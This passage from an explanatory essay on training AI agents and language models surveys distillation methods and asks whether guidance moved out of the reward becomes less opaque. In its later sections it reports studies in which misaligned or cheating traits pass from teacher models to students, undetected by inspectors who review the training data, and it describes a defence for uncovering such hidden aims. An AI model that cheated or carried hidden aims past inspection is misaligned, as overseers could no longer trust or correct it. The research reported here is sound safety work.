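With λ = 0.5, an action that the teacher takes 90% of the time and the student 20% of the time gets a nudge of +0.35. The nudge shrinks as the two policies converge. *CADENT* also adjusts how much the student relies on the teacher, based on the student's own experience of each action in each state, so the student can stop following advice that doesn't suit its environment. But the method also rewards progress through the stages of the task, so only part of its guidance is outside the reward.

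With either method, an overseer would need the advice and the rule for phasing it out, as well as the reward, to explain what the agent does during training.

### A teacher that scores every word

Much of the recent work on language models uses on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. Each token's advantage is

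log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.05, the advantage is about −2.3, so training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gave it 0.6, the advantage is about +0.18.

In an example from Thinking Machines, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It didn't penalise the final answer, because that followed from the earlier tokens. A pass/fail reward would have penalised every token equally.

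The savings can be large. Thinking Machines trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up in under 10 steps, and the company estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less computing. It also cites results from the team behind the Qwen3 models:

| Method | Score on the 2024 AIME | GPU hours |
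|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In the company's experiment, the slow run produced the teacher, so distillation saved nothing the first time. Like ExpRD, distillation passes on a solution that already exists, in this case one that the slow run had found.

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* that two successful students didn't solve any problem that the original model couldn't solve with enough attempts. Distillation had made correct answers more frequent. That can still be very useful before training with a sparse reward, because such training depends on the success rate.

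Scoring every token isn't necessarily much more informative than scoring some of them. In *DIAL-OPD* (2026), a student that learned from a random 10% of its tokens reached 70.6% accuracy, one that used 30% reached 72.6%, and one that used them all reached 71.2%. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that many tokens lead to nearly the same update, so counting them can greatly overstate how much a student has to learn from.

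It is debatable whether this guidance is outside the reward. Cui and colleagues show that matching the teacher in this way is mathematically equivalent to maximising a reward, the logarithm of the teacher's probability for each token, plus a bonus for keeping the student's choices varied. That reward can be written in one line, but the probabilities in it come from the teacher, a neural network with billions of parameters.

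*Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) shows that shaping can be moved entirely into a teacher. It trained a driving agent on a dense reward, froze the agent, and used it to teach a student whose own environment gave only a sparse reward. An inspector who read the student's reward would find no shaping, even though the dense reward had shaped its teacher.

### Learning from error messages

A model can also act as its own teacher. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) had a model write a program and collected written feedback on it, such as a report of a division by zero on line 73. They added this feedback to the model's prompt and had the model recalculate the probability of every token in its original program. Tokens that became less likely were probably part of the mistake, so training discouraged them.

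On competitive programming problems, the method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. It can also learn when every attempt in a group fails, because the error messages differ even when the rewards are all zero. On problems so hard that 64 attempts would rarely produce a solution, it found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

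*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model revise its answer after reading a critique, then trains it to give the improved answer on the first attempt.

This is the most promising of these routes for legibility because people can read error messages and critiques, though they can't read how the model turns a message into thousands of token scores. Those scores can also mislead, even when the teacher is fixed. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that judging each token without regard to where it leads can produce a worse policy. In its two-step example, training this way reaches an expected reward of 1/3, while training that accounts for later steps reaches 2/5.

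### When the teacher rewards the wrong answers

Thinking Machines calls the teacher's signal "unhackable", meaning a student that closely matches the teacher must be producing output the teacher rates as likely. This is true, but a teacher can give high scores to text that it would almost never generate.

Cui and colleagues found this when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model taught a smaller one that had not been fine-tuned. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and none of the teacher's own answers. The training curves looked normal. A likely reason is that repetition is easy to predict, so once a student starts repeating itself, the teacher assigns a high probability to each further repetition.

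The fault was visible before training in the teacher's scores, though not in the teacher's own answers. When the researchers ranked the untrained student's answers by score, the top tenth contained unusually many long, repetitive ones. In a pairing that worked well, the top-ranked answers were shorter and more often correct.

The researchers then excluded from training any answers that hit the length limit, which raised average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%. A student that had already learned from demonstrations avoided the collapse and reached 16.4%.

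### Aims that nobody wrote down

The main objection to moving guidance out of the reward is that teachers, datasets and curricula also reflect unstated aims, so the move may only relocate the opacity. Some transfers are harmless and intended. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a teacher that passed its tendency toward shorter reasoning to a student without any task-specific reward, so an overseer would not have found the cause by looking in a reward.

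Other transfers are harder to detect. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. For example, a student trained on number sequences generated by a teacher that prefers owls comes to prefer owls too.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether this also happens when the teacher writes nothing and only scores the student's words. They fine-tuned teachers to give harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and had them score students' answers to harmless prompts. The table shows how often Llama models then gave coherent but misaligned answers on test questions:

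| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 6.7% |
| Misaligned teacher | 83.3% |
| Student after distillation on harmless general prompts | 67.2% |
| Student after distillation on mathematics problems | 24.5% |

In another test, the researchers removed misaligned answers before each update, but this did not reduce the transfer. An inspector could therefore have approved every prompt and answer used in training and still missed the problem. Aligned teachers also restored misaligned students to nearly their original state through the same channel.

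The trait can be a tendency to cheat. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, altered a teacher's internal activity so that it always tried to cheat in a chess game it couldn't win honestly. They trained students on the teacher's number sequences and its probabilities for each next token. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

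A dataset can steer a model toward an aim even if no teacher wrote any of it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that introduces a teacher's bias by selecting existing examples that the teacher agrees with. Choosing problems for a curriculum is also selection, but that doesn't show that ordinary curricula transmit hidden traits.

These effects have limits. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), the transfer is much weaker between different models than between copies of the same one, and a constraint during training can suppress it without harming performance. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, which adjusts a model through a small set of added parameters. But in self-distillation a model teaches itself, so the teacher and student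 necessarily share the same origins. Self-distillation is already in commercial use, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists Cursor's Composer 2.5 as an example.

### Evidence that the opacity had shrunk

One kind of evidence would be a reliable way to find an aim that nobody knew to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a method in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. They assume that a hidden trait affects everything a teacher model produces, while its skills vary from task to task. They therefore fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and look for a change that is nearly the same in every copy.

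For example, suppose three datasets shift a model by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of a hidden trait, and by 0, 3 and 6 in the direction of coding skill. The average shift is 1 for the trait and 3 for coding. Dividing each average by the variance of the shifts gives about 150 for the trait and 0.5 for coding, so the trait stands out. The researchers then exaggerate the shift toward the trait until the model reveals it, for instance by mentioning an animal in unrelated conversations.

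The method found hidden animal preferences although nobody specified what to look for, and removing them barely affected performance on the tasks. It may not work for reward hacking, though, because Egan and colleagues assume that the trait doesn't help with the tasks. A tendency to cheat helps wherever the tests are weak, so it could vary with the task, as a skill does.

Comparing the routes on one task would give more direct evidence. Researchers could plant the same unwanted aim in a shaped reward, a teacher and a set of practice problems, adjusted so that students learned equally fast from each. Inspectors with equal time would then try to find the aim and predict the trained system's behaviour. If they did better with the teacher or the practice problems than with the shaped reward, moving the guidance out of the reward would have made it less opaque. None of the distillation studies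 described here makes this comparison.

Researchers could also run a simpler test without planting an aim. They could train one group of students with guidance and another without it until both did equally well on the task reward, then compare how the groups behave in situations the reward doesn't cover. If the guidance had only sped up learning, the groups should behave alike. Consistent differences between the groups, larger than those within each group, would suggest that the guided students had picked up aims from the guidance. The unguided students would also have to be able to learn the task, so the test would work best where guidance saves time but isn't essential.
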